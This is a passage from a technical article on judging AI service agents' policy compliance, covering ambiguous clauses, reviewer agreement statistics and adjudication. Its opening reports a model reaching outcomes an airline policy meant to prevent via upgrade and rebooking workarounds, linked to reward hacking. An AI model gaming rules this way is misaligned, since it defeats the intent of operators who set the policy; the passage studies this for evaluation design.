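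Anthropic's November 2025 model, Claude Opus 4.5, found this route by itself during τ²-Bench tests, according to its system card. It also found the other workaround, cancelling and rebooking. The benchmark expected the agent to refuse, so the model lost marks. The system card describes the upgrade as a way to stay within the letter of the policy while reaching an outcome that its authors meant to prevent.

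Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, calls the same route "insightful (and legitimate)". It adds that in other contexts a clever path around a constraint could count as reward hacking, in which a model games a rule or objective in a way nobody intended. The launch post doesn't strictly contradict the system card, but a reviewer working from the post would probably label the episode compliant, while one working from the system card might not.

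Both sides have reasonable arguments. Airlines sell basic economy cheaply because it is inflexible, and a customer who pays for an upgrade has arguably bought the flexibility that comes with it. That defence is weaker if the agent then moves the customer back to the cheaper cabin, an optional last step that the system card also mentions.

Anthropic corrected the airline tasks to deal with the loopholes and other errors in set-up and grading. Opus 4.5's score rose from 70.1% to 87.8%, while that of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, rose from 70% to 77.4%. The two models had scored almost the same on the original tasks but were about ten points apart on the corrected ones. Because Anthropic fixed several kinds of error at once, the scores don't show how much of the change came from the loopholes. Anthropic recommended against using the original airline section to compare models or measure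 policy adherence.

It also tested a revised policy. When the text said explicitly that the aim was to prevent any path to a modification, not only a direct one, the model stopped using the workarounds.

### Opposite answers under one clause

Sierra took a different approach in τ³-Bench, which includes fixes contributed by users of the benchmark. It changed tasks but kept the airline and retail policies word for word from τ²-Bench. Cao compared the published files and found changes in 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven that the audit had linked to gaps. A random selection of 29 tasks would have had a 1.6% chance of including all seven, so other people had also found fault with these tasks.

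Sierra had instead rewritten the simulated customers' instructions and the answer keys. In one task, the customer now asks the agent to upgrade the cabin and then change the flights, and doing so is correct under the key. In another, the customer refuses any upgrade, and the correct action under the key is to refuse to change the flights. Cao describes these as opposite answers under the same clause.

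Both revised answers would be correct under a rule that lets agents use the upgrade route if the customer asks for it. But the policy contains no such rule, so a reader would have to infer it from the customers' scripts. It is also unclear what the agent should do for a customer who would happily pay for an upgrade but hasn't thought of it. Cao proposes adding one sentence that tells agents not to suggest an upgrade as a workaround unless the customer explicitly requests one.

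Sierra also reversed the answer on the delay certificates. In both tasks, the customer no longer wants to change or cancel the booking, and the answer key no longer includes a payment. Cao takes the reversal as evidence that the clause is ambiguous, since the original annotator and the later maintainers read it differently. The reversal could also mean that the original key was simply wrong, as Princeton HAL's list suggests.

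A benchmark's maintainers can write simulated customers who never ask questions the policy doesn't settle. Operators of a deployed service can't control what customers ask, so they have to change the policy or keep deciding similar cases one at a time.

### Amazon's return policy

Benchmark designers usually write their own policies, which tend to be shorter and tidier than real ones. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) instead uses Amazon's public return policy, which requires most products to come back in "original or unused condition" but doesn't define the phrase. It's therefore unclear whether headphones that a customer wore for two hours qualify.

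Borkakoty and colleagues had a language model propose ambiguities in the policy, and two experts checked them. A second model wrote 500 return requests that depended on those ambiguities. The researchers cut the requests to 40 and paired each with ten simulated customers, for 400 scenarios. A conversation could end in a full refund, a partial refund, a gift card, a replacement, a denial, a transfer to a person, or the customer giving up.

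Four models, GPT-5, GPT-4.1, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.6-35B, handled every scenario. All four reached the same outcome in 4.2% of scenarios, and each reached a different one in 13.3%. In the remaining 82.4%, at least two agreed, but not all four.

The 4.2% figure is striking, but it needs several qualifications:

- Borkakoty and colleagues chose tasks that produce disagreement. They ran 60 shortlisted tasks three times each, kept the 35 that gave different outcomes, and added only five that didn't.
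- Agreement among four models is a demanding standard. In a smaller sample, GPT-4.1 matched GPT-5 in 21% of scenarios and Qwen in 42%.
- The models were inconsistent with themselves too. Two runs of the same model on the same scenario agreed between 29% of the time (gpt-oss-120b) and 70% (GPT-4.1). The simulated customer also behaved differently from run to run, which accounts for some of this.
- Some differences between outcomes are mostly a matter of names. In an airline version based on Ryanair's policies, GPT-5's outcome varied across three runs in 46 of 100 scenarios, but in only 23 after the researchers merged labels that meant nearly the same thing.

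Actions with different outcomes can have the same compliance label. If the policy allows either a refund or a replacement, an agent that provides either one complies.

The researchers also asked people a question closer to the one compliance reviewers face. For ten of the tasks, expert annotators read the request and the policy, without seeing what any model had done, and ticked every outcome an agent might plausibly choose. They ticked about four outcomes per task. Their sets matched exactly only 10% of the time, and the average overlap between sets was 0.46.

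The overlap is the number of outcomes that both annotators ticked, divided by the number that at least one of them ticked. If one ticks full refund, partial refund and transfer, and the other ticks full refund, transfer and denial, they share two of the four outcomes ticked, so the overlap is 0.5. The annotators' lists had a good deal in common, even though they rarely matched completely. Ten tasks are too few to estimate reliably how often this would happen elsewhere.

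*DRIP-R* also contains much lower agreement figures from a separate exercise, in which annotators rated finished conversations from 1 to 5 on 11 measures. These figures are easy to misread because the measures included wordiness and service to the customer's interests as well as policy adherence. Pairs of annotators gave the same score 23% of the time and scores within one point of each other 72% of the time. Their average weighted Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.04, or almost none.

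These were ratings of quality, not yes-or-no verdicts on compliance. Two people who give a conversation 3 and 4 for policy adherence may both believe the agent complied. The kappa of 0.04 is therefore poor evidence about whether reviewers can agree on compliance labels.

### A score for ambiguity

To decide which clauses to rewrite first, an organisation needs a way to compare them. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score called DELTA, which measures how much readers disagree when they apply a policy to concrete cases.

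Each reader answers two questions about a case: does the policy permit it, and does the policy prohibit it? With yes counted as 1 and no as 0, the reader's judgement is:

x = (permits + (1 − prohibits)) / 2

A reader who answers "permits" and "does not prohibit" scores 1, and one who answers the reverse scores 0. Someone who thinks the policy neither permits nor prohibits the case scores 0.5. If m is the average of x over all readers, the ambiguity score for the case is:

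d = 4 × m × (1 − m)

Suppose seven of ten readers say the policy permits the $50 certificate and three say it prohibits it. Then m is 0.7 and the score is 4 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.84. The score is twice the chance that two verdicts drawn at random from the group conflict, which is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. This chance can't exceed 0.5, so doubling it gives a scale from 0 to 1. The score isn't proportional to the number of dissenters, and one dissenter among ten readers already produces a score of 0.36.

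The score divides exactly into two parts, one for indecision within each reader and one for disagreement between readers:

d = 4 × (average of x(1 − x)) + 4 × (variance of x)

This is useful because very different sets of answers can produce the same total:

| Answers from ten readers | Indecision | Disagreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 say permitted, 3 say prohibited | 0 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 4 say permitted, 6 can't say either way | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.84 |
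| All 10 can't say either way | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, all the readers find the policy clear but interpret it in opposite ways, so the drafter needs to find out which words they read differently. In the second row, most readers can't find a rule that applies, so the policy probably needs a new clause.

DELTA averages scores over a set of cases to get a score for the whole policy, so the result depends on which cases are chosen. If readers agree completely on 18 of 20 cases, which score 0, and the other two score 0.84, the policy scores 0.084. That low score would be misleading if those two cases made up half of what customers ask for. Dong and colleagues stress that the scores are relative and are meaningful only for comparing policies tested on the same cases with the same kind of readers.

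Because human readers are expensive, Dong and colleagues also built a version in which a language model answers as a range of imagined people. They tested it on 20 university speech policies and 20 real campus controversies, with 30 US adults reading each policy. The rank correlation between the model-based and human scores was 0.48 (1 would mean an identical ordering), which is moderate agreement in a single domain. Asking a language model directly to rate each policy's ambiguity worked much less well.

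The study did not apply DELTA to an agent's tool calls or to a company's service policy. The campus readers were members of the public, balanced by political party, and trained reviewers might conflict less, or about different things. A conflicting answer can also come from either an ambiguous clause or a careless reader, and the score doesn't show which. A team that tries DELTA on its own reviewers should ask them for reasons as well as verdicts.

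Some evidence suggests that unclear wording leads to disputes. Dong and colleagues cite a study of prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the contract's text decides who wins. A language model used a scoring guide to rate each contract's clarity. In a pair where only one contract later led to a dispute, the scores would identify that contract about 75% of the time. But the scoring guide was specific to such contracts.

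### How much to leave open

One reason for an organisation to remove ambiguities from its policy is fairness. People should be able to know what a rule requires, and vague rules let officials enforce them selectively. American courts can strike down a criminal law for these reasons under the void-for-vagueness doctrine.

*DRIP-R* gives some idea of how an agent might use such latitude. Borkakoty and colleagues gave agents different personalities, and in all four models the "direct" agents denied the most requests and the "very helpful" ones the fewest. Extraverted and neurotic customers also did better relative to the company's interests, and agreeable ones worse, but the correlations were tiny (0.11 at most). Few companies would want a refund to depend on these differences, but the experiment didn't test whether clearer rules would remove them.

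However, nobody can foresee every case. Ramp's example of finance teams that approve reasonable expenses slightly outside the policy shows why people value flexibility. A strict rule can also be clear and still bad. Compliance with "Refuse any return if the customer has opened the package" is easy to label, but the rule would turn away a customer who opened the box and found the wrong product.

Human employees also have supervisors, past decisions and escalation procedures to help them use discretion sensibly. Cao points out, as do Borkakoty and colleagues, that agents may lack these supports, so a vague clause that works well enough for experienced staff may work badly for an agent. A company can provide similar support by giving its agents a record of past decisions and a person to consult.

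Borkakoty and colleagues also compared ways of reducing ambiguity by running 80 scenarios with the original policy, with a clarified policy, and with a fixed rule in the agent's instructions that dictated how to resolve the ambiguity. The clarified policy improved 14 of 16 average scores across the four models. The fixed rule did worse on average than the clarified policy, which the researchers attribute to the rule forcing outcomes that contradicted the model's own reasoning. An LLM judge gave these scores, and such judges can be sensitive to a policy's wording, so the results only modestly support explaining a rule over dictating the result.

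Dong and colleagues found that more ambiguous proposals did not win broader support in four online public consultations, on ride-hailing in Taiwan and climate policy in Austria. They were testing another argument sometimes made for ambiguity, a political one, that people who disagree about details can still adopt a vaguely worded policy together. The comparison was observational and used the model-based scores, so vague wording could still help people agree in negotiations inside a company.

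Much of the conflict between rules and discretion disappears if the policy grants discretion explicitly. Suppose a policy lets an agent offer up to $50 when it judges that a delay caused real inconvenience. In similar circumstances, an agent that offers nothing and one that offers $30 both comply, while one that offers $80 violates the policy. Reviewers can label all three cases without deciding which offer was wisest. Actions under the original certificate clause are harder to label because the clause leaves the limits of the agent's discretion unclear.

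The policy can require the agent to transfer the customer to a named team in situations the drafters did not foresee, and reviewers can then check whether the agent did so. The drafters can also state the policy's purpose, as Anthropic did in its revised wording. A stated purpose covers workarounds that nobody has thought of, but reviewers must judge whether an action defeats that purpose, and they may disagree about that too.

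New policy wording applies only to actions taken after it comes into force. If a company bans the upgrade route on 1 June, an agent that used it in May did not break the new rule. Reviewers should keep the label "the policy does not settle this" for the May episode unless someone with authority over the policy decides what the old text meant.

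## How often human reviewers disagree, and how agreement is measured

An organisation can test its reviewers by having two of them label the same cases separately. If they often disagree, either at least one is often wrong or the policy supports both answers. Agreement is weaker evidence that the labels are correct, because both reviewers can make the same mistake.

### Raw agreement and chance

Raw agreement is the share of cases that both reviewers label the same way. It is easy to understand, but some of the agreement happens by chance. Two reviewers who each mark a random half of the cases as violations will agree on about 50% of all cases. If each marks a random 7% as violations, they will agree on about 87%, and almost all of those will be cases they both labeled compliant.

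Cohen's kappa measures how much better the reviewers do than that:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. For a label with two values, *Veritas* (2026), a study of automatic checks on agents' work, gives the chance term as:

p_e = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

p₁ and p₂ are the shares of cases that the first and second reviewers mark as violations. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

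Gwet's AC1 has the same form but a different chance term, where π is the average of p₁ and p₂:

AC1 = (p_o − p_γ) / (1 − p_γ), with p_γ = 2π(1 − π)

As violations become rare, kappa's estimate of chance agreement rises towards 100% and AC1's falls towards zero. So the two statistics can differ widely on the same labels, as in the right-hand column below. Both columns describe 100 invented cases.

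| | Half are violations | Violations are rare |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers say violation | 45 | 2 |
| Both say compliant | 45 | 88 |
| Only reviewer A says violation | 5 | 5 |
| Only reviewer B says violation | 5 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement under kappa | 50% | 87% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Chance agreement under AC1 | 50% | 13% |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

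In the right-hand column each reviewer marks seven cases as violations, so:

p_e = 0.07² + 0.93² = 0.8698, and κ = (0.90 − 0.8698) / 0.1302 ≈ 0.23

p_γ = 2 × 0.07 × 0.93 = 0.1302, and AC1 = (0.90 − 0.1302) / 0.8698 ≈ 0.89

### Why rare violations lower kappa

The same two reviewers could have produced both columns. Suppose each labels 95% of violations and 95% of compliant cases correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The expected counts then round to those in the left-hand column if half the cases are violations, and to those in the right-hand column if 2% are.

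The reviewers are equally careful whether violations are common or rare, but their violation labels are much less reliable when violations are rare. Among 100 cases with two real violations, a reviewer catches about 1.9 and wrongly marks about 4.9 compliant cases as violations, so only 28% of that reviewer's violation labels are correct. A kappa of 0.23 reflects how unreliable those labels are, but it is a poor measure of how carefully the reviewers worked.

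AC1 has the opposite weakness, in that it can be high even when one reviewer's labels carry no information. Suppose one reviewer marks seven of 100 cases as violations and a colleague passes all 100 without reading them. Raw agreement is 93% and AC1 is 0.92, while kappa is correctly 0.

The four counts are the best thing to publish, since readers can calculate every statistic from them. The overlap on violations is also useful. It is the share of cases marked as a violation by at least one reviewer that were marked by both, which is 45 of 55 (82%) in the left-hand column and 2 of 12 (17%) in the right. A report should also give the labels from before the reviewers conferred and explain how the team chose the cases, because a set enriched with suspected violations will usually give a higher kappa than ordinary traffic, even with the same reviewers.

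These figures are unstable because the counts are small. If one of the ten disagreements in the right-hand column had been an agreed violation, kappa would have been 0.35 instead of 0.23.

### Three or more reviewers

Cohen's kappa compares two people who have both labelled every case. Many review teams don't work that way. Five people may share a queue, with each case going to whichever two are free. Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of reviewers, missing labels, and ordered answers such as ratings from 1 to 5, where a gap of one point should count for less than a gap of four:

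α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

It adds little when two reviewers give yes-or-no labels and none are missing. It is 0.24 on the rare-violation cases above, so it has the same problem.

*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) used alpha because it had three annotators. The benchmark tests whether agents notice risks in everyday tasks, such as a request to shut down a computer at midnight when an intensive-care monitor is running. The chance column below is calculated from the two published figures beside it.

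| Question | Possible answers | Cases | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How fully did the agent's reasoning recognise the risk? | 4 | 82 | 63.8% | 26% | 0.512 |
| What kind of response did the agent choose? | 6 | 77 | 78.4% | 20% | 0.729 |
| Was the action safe? | 2 | 84 | 88.9% | 54% | 0.759 |

Raw agreement on safety was ten points higher than on the kind of response, but correcting for chance agreement removes most of that difference, because annotators are more likely to match by luck when they have two possible answers than when they have six. They agreed least on the question about recognising risk, even though it had fewer possible answers than the one about responses. For that question they had to grade a passage of reasoning, which is probably harder than classifying what an agent did.

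Shang and colleagues also report an overall alpha of 0.742, above the 0.667 they take as the minimum for tentative conclusions. But 0.742 is too high, because pooling all the labels makes chance agreement look lower than it is on any one question. For example, "safe" can never match an answer to a different question. The average of the three alphas, weighted by number of cases, is 0.67.

The safety question also differs from policy compliance because it concerned one risk, described in a written explanation. A compliance reviewer has to find the relevant rules in a policy and check all of them.

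### Im's 120 episodes

The labelling task in Im's study of simulated airline and retail service is closer to a compliance reviewer's job. Im and a colleague who is a product manager labelled 120 episodes on three questions without seeing any automated verdicts. They practised on one episode and then froze the labelling guide. The guide's steps were to check what the policy permits, then whether its preconditions held, and then what the agent did.

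| Question | Episodes with the same label | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request handled correctly | 101 of 120 | 0.842 | 0.686 | 0.685 |
| Data change right | 90 of 120 | 0.750 | 0.477 | 0.526 |
| Policy obeyed, first round | 78 of 120 | 0.650 | 0.317 | 0.315 |
| Policy obeyed, second round | 89 of 120 | 0.742 | 0.306 | 0.595 |

The annotators agreed least about policy, although both had the full policy document. Im had planned for this possibility. The two held one meeting and settled on the final-state criterion, under which an agent that corrects its own misstep complies. They then relabelled the policy question separately, once, and did not repeat this to reach a target level of agreement. There was still a disagreement on at least one question in 62 of the 120 episodes, and the pair resolved these later in a joint meeting.

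Raw agreement on policy rose by nine percentage points after the change, but kappa barely changed. Im attributes this to the rare-violation effect. Both annotators labeled more episodes compliant in the second round, which raised the agreement expected by chance from about 49% to 63%. AC1, which Im had chosen in advance to report alongside kappa, nearly doubled.

This explanation is correct but incomplete. The published figures are enough to work out the underlying counts, which are less encouraging. In the second round, the annotators agreed that 76 episodes were compliant and 13 were violations. Those 13 are 30% of the 44 episodes that at least one annotator called a violation. The first-round figures fit two sets of counts, which put this share at either 42% or 53%. Narrowing the criterion therefore helped the annotators agree on which episodes were compliant, but they agreed less on which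 were violations.

The second round would be an improvement for an organisation that wants to confirm that most episodes are fine, but no better than the first for one that wants a list of violations. A single agreement figure doesn't show this difference.

The sample is too small to detect small differences in agreement. A rough 95% interval for the first-round kappa runs from 0.15 to 0.48, so the drop to 0.306 could be due to chance. Im also chose episodes partly by how the automated evaluators disagreed about them, which probably made the set harder to judge than ordinary traffic. On the other hand, two colleagues may share assumptions that outsiders don't, which would inflate the measured agreement.

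### Do narrow rules produce agreement?

Mishra and colleagues found almost no disagreement in *PROBE*, their simulated flight-booking service. Two people labelled 208 instances from 85 episodes, deciding for each instance whether the agent had broken one particular rule. The four rules required the agent to mention premium options when they were available, suggest a round trip when a return was plausible, get explicit confirmation before changing anything, and not reveal internal pricing codes. The annotators disagreed on one instance, for a raw agreement of 99.5% and a kappa of 0.985.

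About 20% of Mishra and colleagues' instances were violations, compared with 24% of the policy labels in Im's second round. These rates are too similar to explain the gap between this result and Im's.

A natural explanation is that reviewers agree more easily on narrow rules than on a whole policy. Suppose two reviewers check 20 rules in each episode and agree on 98% of individual verdicts, and that their disagreements are independent. They will agree on all 20 rules in about 67% of episodes (0.98²⁰), or about 90% if they agree on 99.5% of individual verdicts. Reviewers can therefore disagree often about a whole policy even if each rule is fairly clear, although two reviewers who disagree about one rule may still both call the episode a violation because they agree that another was broken.

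The four rules in *PROBE* were narrow, but Mishra and colleagues picked them because they require judgement about meaning. A reviewer cannot look up whether a return trip is "plausible", for example. If narrowness is what helped, rules don't seem to need to be checkable by a program to get that benefit.

But the comparison has two other explanations. Both annotators were authors of the study, so they probably shared an understanding of each rule beyond its text. Two newly hired reviewers with only the written rules might disagree about what counts as mentioning a premium option. Some cases may also have been easy. In the main evaluations, only 18 of 1,244 tool calls held, booked or cancelled anything. An agent that changes nothing can't break a rule about confirming changes, so any two readers would agree that it complied with that rule.

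*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies deposit money to compensate users when an agent breaks a stated promise. To check the labels used in the paper's experiments, two people separately labelled 30 random runs from τ³-Bench and 30 from ClawsBench, which has office tasks in simulated workplace services.

The two human reviewers on ClawsBench judged whole runs against a policy with many rules, yet they agreed on 27 of 30 runs (90%), largely because most runs were plainly compliant. Their kappa was 0.52. These figures imply that they agreed on only two violations, so the kappa depends heavily on a couple of runs. AC1 for the same labels would be about 0.87.

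On τ³-Bench, 84% of the airline and retail runs contained a violation, according to a majority vote of three language models. Kappa is as sensitive to class imbalance when compliant cases are rare as when violations are, so kappas from the two benchmarks would be hard to compare even if the same people labelled both.

| Study | What the label covers | Cases | Raw agreement | Chance-corrected | Overlap on violations |
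|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Im, first round | Whole policy, every step or final state left open | 120 | 65% | κ = 0.32 | 42% or 53% |
| Im, second round | Whole policy, final state | 120 | 74% | κ = 0.31 | 30% |
| Mishra and colleagues | One rule at a time | 208 | 99.5% | κ = 0.985 | 98% |
| Hua and colleagues, ClawsBench | Whole policy, whole run | 30 | 90% | κ = 0.52 | 40% |
| Shang and colleagues | Safety against one stated risk | 84 | 89% | α = 0.76 | Not published |

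All of these labels come from simulations. The pattern is consistent with narrow questions helping reviewers agree, but it is weak evidence because the studies differ in so many ways. A direct test would take people who had no part in writing a policy, have half of them label whole episodes and the other half label the same episodes one policy clause at a time, and compare agreement in the two groups. An organisation could run this test inexpensively on its own traces.

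In the meantime, labelling by clause has another advantage. When reviewers disagree about an episode, the team can see which rule they disagree about.

### Four causes of disagreement

Suppose a policy lets an agent waive a $50 change fee if a delay caused the customer "serious inconvenience". A flight leaves two hours late, the customer complains, and the agent waives the fee. One reviewer labels this compliant and another labels it a violation. They could disagree for at least four reasons:

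- The stricter reviewer misread the delay as 20 minutes. This is a slip, and the reviewer would correct it on a second look.
- The customer had explained in an earlier chat that the delay made them miss a connecting flight, and only one reviewer's packet included that chat. The evidence was incomplete.
- One reviewer thinks that "delay" means a late departure and the other thinks it means a late arrival, and the plane made up the time in the air. They read the policy differently.
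- Both know the facts and read the rule the same way, but one thinks that a missed dinner is serious and the other doesn't. They have different values.

Each cause needs a different response. A second look or a majority vote can catch slips, and a better packet can supply missing evidence. If reviewers read the policy differently, its text needs to be clearer. A majority vote is much less suitable in that case, since the result may depend on who was on shift. If reviewers differ in values, someone with authority needs to choose a standard, or the policy needs to openly leave the choice to the agent.

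A team can check for slips by returning some cases to the same reviewer a few weeks later, mixed in with new ones. Slips alone are unlikely to explain why Im's annotators at first disagreed about policy on 35% of cases. If two reviewers each mislabel a random 5% of cases, they will disagree on 9.5%. To disagree on 35%, each would have to mislabel about 23%.

If disagreements were random slips, they should go both ways about equally often. In Im's first round, the published statistics imply that 42 disagreements about policy split 34 to 8, with one annotator much stricter than the other. Different standards would produce this pattern, but so would carelessness, if one annotator tended to overlook breaches in long transcripts.

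Short written reasons from reviewers can help distinguish the other causes of disagreement. If two reviewers cite different facts, the team should check the evidence, and if they cite different clauses, it should check the policy. Hua and colleagues describe a ClawsBench case where the policy was the problem. The user named a file, and the agent shared it after reading only its metadata. One clause required the agent to read a file's contents before sharing it, while another allowed it to share confidential files that the task named as safe. The two people who judged the case disagreed about whether this was a violation, and reading the trace more carefully would not have settled it.

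Different readings and different values are the hardest causes of disagreement to tell apart, because people's values affect which reading seems natural to them. Someone who thinks that airlines treat customers badly may sincerely read "serious inconvenience" broadly. One approach is to ask reviewers both whether the policy permits the action and whether they would have taken it themselves. If they agree on the first question and differ on the second, their difference in values hasn't affected the compliance label. Agreement was low in *DRIP-R*, where annotators rated the quality of conversations, perhaps partly because such ratings involve questions of the second kind.

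### Modelling each reviewer

Asking reviewers for their reasons takes time, and people can't always explain their own judgements. An annotator policy model is meant to infer a reviewer's standard from their labels alone. It is a statistical model of one reviewer that predicts, from the features of a case, which label they would give. "Policy" here means the reviewer's own working rule, which may not match the written one.

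Suppose the features include whether the agent charged a customer without permission and whether it later refunded the charge. One reviewer's labels may fit the every-step criterion and the other's the final-state criterion. Where the models fitted to each reviewer's labels predict different labels, the reviewers probably have different standards, and the team can ask them directly about refunds. Where a reviewer's label differs from their own model's prediction, the label may be a slip.

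That last inference is unreliable unless the model is very accurate. Suppose a reviewer labels 500 cases and slips on 3% of them, or 15. If the model gets 8% of the other 485 wrong, it also flags 39 labels where the reviewer was consistent. Even if the model flags all 15 slips, they make up only 28% of the 54 flagged labels. Rechecking these labels is much more productive than rechecking a random sample, but a flag alone isn't enough reason to overturn a label. Some of the apparent errors will also be cases where the reviewer noticed something important that the model's features leave out.

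The models need many labels, and violations are usually scarce. In Im's second round, one annotator marked only 20 violations, spread over two policies in which Cao counted 37 "if" clauses. That is too few for any method to learn how a person reads each clause. A team would do better to model a few frequently disputed clauses, using an enriched set of cases for each.

An annotator policy model can't show that evidence was missing from every packet, since both reviewers may follow their usual rules on the wrong facts. It also can't by itself show whether reviewers differ over the policy's meaning or over values, because either produces a stable rule. A team can try to find out by clarifying the wording and having both reviewers label the cases again. If their models converge, the wording was probably the problem. If a gap remains, different values become a more likely explanation.

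Im's change of criterion was roughly a test of this kind, without the models. After the annotators met and agreed how to treat corrected missteps, their disagreements about policy fell from 42 to 31. The remaining 31 were still split unevenly, 24 to 7.

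## Adjudication: turning disagreement into a recorded decision

When reviewers label a case differently, an organisation that wants one reference label has to decide which reviewer to follow or conclude that the policy doesn't support a single answer. Adjudication is the procedure for making and recording that decision.

### Votes, senior reviewers, meetings and rulings

A majority vote is simple and corrects most one-off mistakes. If three reviewers each mislabel a random 5% of cases, the majority is wrong in about 0.7% (3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³).

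Voting works badly when the policy supports both labels. Suppose 60% of qualified reviewers read an ambiguous clause leniently and 40% read it strictly. A random panel of three will choose the lenient label 65% of the time, and two panels will disagree on the same case 46% of the time. The organisation could then hold opposite reference labels for identical actions.

A senior third reviewer is more consistent, because the same person decides every contested case. But that person's misreadings also become the organisation's reference labels. It helps if senior reviewers label the case before they see the first two labels. Otherwise they may just choose between their colleagues' labels and overlook the possibility that the policy doesn't settle the case.

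In a consensus meeting, the reviewers go through the evidence together. This works well when one of them missed a fact, since the other can point to it in the trace. It works less well when they interpret a policy clause differently, because the more confident or senior person may prevail.

Only the policy's owner, the person or team with authority to change the text, can decide what an ambiguous clause should mean from now on. Owners may be responsible for the agent's results, which gives them a reason to prefer the lenient reading. Adjudicators can reduce this pressure by asking about the clause in general terms before revealing how many past episodes depend on the answer.

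These methods work best in sequence. A third reviewer or a meeting can deal with mistakes and missing evidence first, so the owner needs to see only the cases where reviewers agree on the facts but interpret the policy differently.

### Estimating each reviewer's error rates

A majority vote gives a careless reviewer as much weight as a careful one. Dawid and Skene's 1979 statistical model avoids this. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), they designed it to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers, and it is now widely used to combine labels from many people.

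The Dawid-Skene model assumes that each case has one true label, which nobody observes, and that each reviewer has fixed error rates. *Ensemble learning using individual neonatal data for seizure detection* (2022) sets out the version for yes-or-no labels. Applied to compliance, it has these unknowns:

- t is the true share of cases that are violations.
- α is the share of true violations that a given reviewer marks as violations.
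- β is the share of truly compliant cases that the reviewer passes.
- μ is the probability that a given case is a violation.

The estimation goes as follows:

1. Start with a guess for each μ, such as the share of reviewers who marked the case as a violation.
2. Treat those guesses as correct and estimate the rates. With y = 1 if the reviewer marked the case as a violation and 0 otherwise, t is the average of μ over all cases, and for each reviewer:

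   α = Σ μy / Σ μ, and β = Σ (1 − μ)(1 − y) / Σ (1 − μ)

3. Use the new rates to recalculate μ for each case:

   μ = tA / (tA + (1 − t)B)

A is the probability of the reviewers' labels if the case is a violation. It is the product of α for every reviewer who marked a violation and 1 − α for every reviewer who didn't. B is the probability of the same labels if the case is compliant, with 1 − β replacing α and β replacing 1 − α.
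4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose 20% of cases are violations. One reviewer catches 90% of violations and passes 98% of compliant cases, while two colleagues each catch 60% and pass 90%. The first reviewer marks a case as a violation and the other two pass it. The probability of these three votes is A = 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the case is a violation and B = 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0162 if it is compliant, so the probability that it is a violation, μ, is 0.69. This result goes against the majority because the first reviewer rarely flags a compliant case, while the other two often miss violations.

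The multiplication is valid only if reviewers' mistakes are independent given the true label. The model also does not account for case difficulty, as *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) notes, so it assigns a reviewer the same error rate on obvious cases as on subtle ones.

The model cannot be estimated from two reviewers' labels alone, because their yes-or-no answers give only three independent proportions and the model has five unknowns. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applies the model to two LLM classifiers and works around this problem by starting the estimate from 400 human labels and assuming that the classifiers are usually right.

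When a policy is ambiguous, a case may have no single true label. Suppose three reviewers label 200 cases. In 160 the policy is clear, and all three correctly find 20 violations and 140 compliant cases. In the other 40, the agent issued a delay certificate without changing the booking, and the policy clause is unclear about whether this is allowed. Two reviewers read the clause leniently and pass all 40, while the third reads it strictly and marks all 40 as violations.

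The model fits these labels perfectly, with an estimated violation rate of 10%, no errors by the two lenient reviewers, and a 22% false-positive rate for the strict reviewer (40 of 180 compliant cases). Under this fit, the certificate cases have zero probability of being violations.

If a second strict reviewer replaces one of the lenient ones, the model again fits perfectly. It now treats all 40 certificate cases as certain violations and estimates that the violation rate is 30% and that the remaining lenient reviewer misses two-thirds of violations. No reviewer has made a mistake in either version, but the model can only treat a different reading as an error, and it treats agreement between reviewers who share a reading as independent confirmation. Labelling more certificate cases would not help, because the reviewers would split the same way.

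The model is therefore better suited to finding careless reviewers on clauses whose meaning the organisation has already settled.

### How Im's annotators settled 80 labels

With only two annotators, Im could not settle disagreements by majority vote. The 62 disputed episodes contained 80 contested labels: 19 on whether the agent handled the request correctly, 31 on policy and 30 on the data change. The annotators resolved these in their meeting by going back to the evidence, and wrote a justification for each decision. Im released both the original and the final labels, so other researchers can check what the meeting changed.

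Adjudication changed the policy labels a lot. Before the meeting, the annotators agreed on 76 compliant episodes and 13 violations. The final labels have 83 compliant episodes and 37 violations, so the annotators settled seven of their 31 disagreements as compliant and 24 as violations. Adopting the stricter annotator's label every time would have given the same totals. Other combinations could too, but the annotators must have kept at least 17 of the 24 violations that only the stricter one had marked.

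Discussing the evidence may tend to add violations, because an annotator who has found a breach can show it to a colleague who overlooked it. The stricter annotator need not have prevailed by force of personality. But the choice of labels matters, because violations make up 31% of the sample under the final labels and would make up 17% under the more lenient annotator's. The written justifications let an outsider judge whether each change was warranted.

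Im also repeated the main comparisons using only the labels on which the annotators had independently agreed. On request handling, for example, a simple program that checks whether required data changes were made matched the human labels more often than an LLM judge did, by 18.2 percentage points with all the labels and 18.6 with only the uncontested ones. On policy, the ranking of the automated evaluators changed, so Im draws no conclusion about which is best.

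Any team with adjudicated labels can repeat this test with almost no extra work. It shows whether a conclusion depends on how the contested cases were settled, but not whether the evaluators would do well on cases like them, since the uncontested cases are probably easier.

The meeting also produced a rule that the agent must still make a change if the customer fully confirms it and then ends the conversation. Failing to do so counts as a wrong decision about the data. Im applied the rule to all seven episodes it covered and wrote a justification for each. Applying it consistently is good practice, but the rule is debatable. If the customer confirms and leaves in the same message, the label correctly records that the change never happened but is a harsh judgment of the agent.

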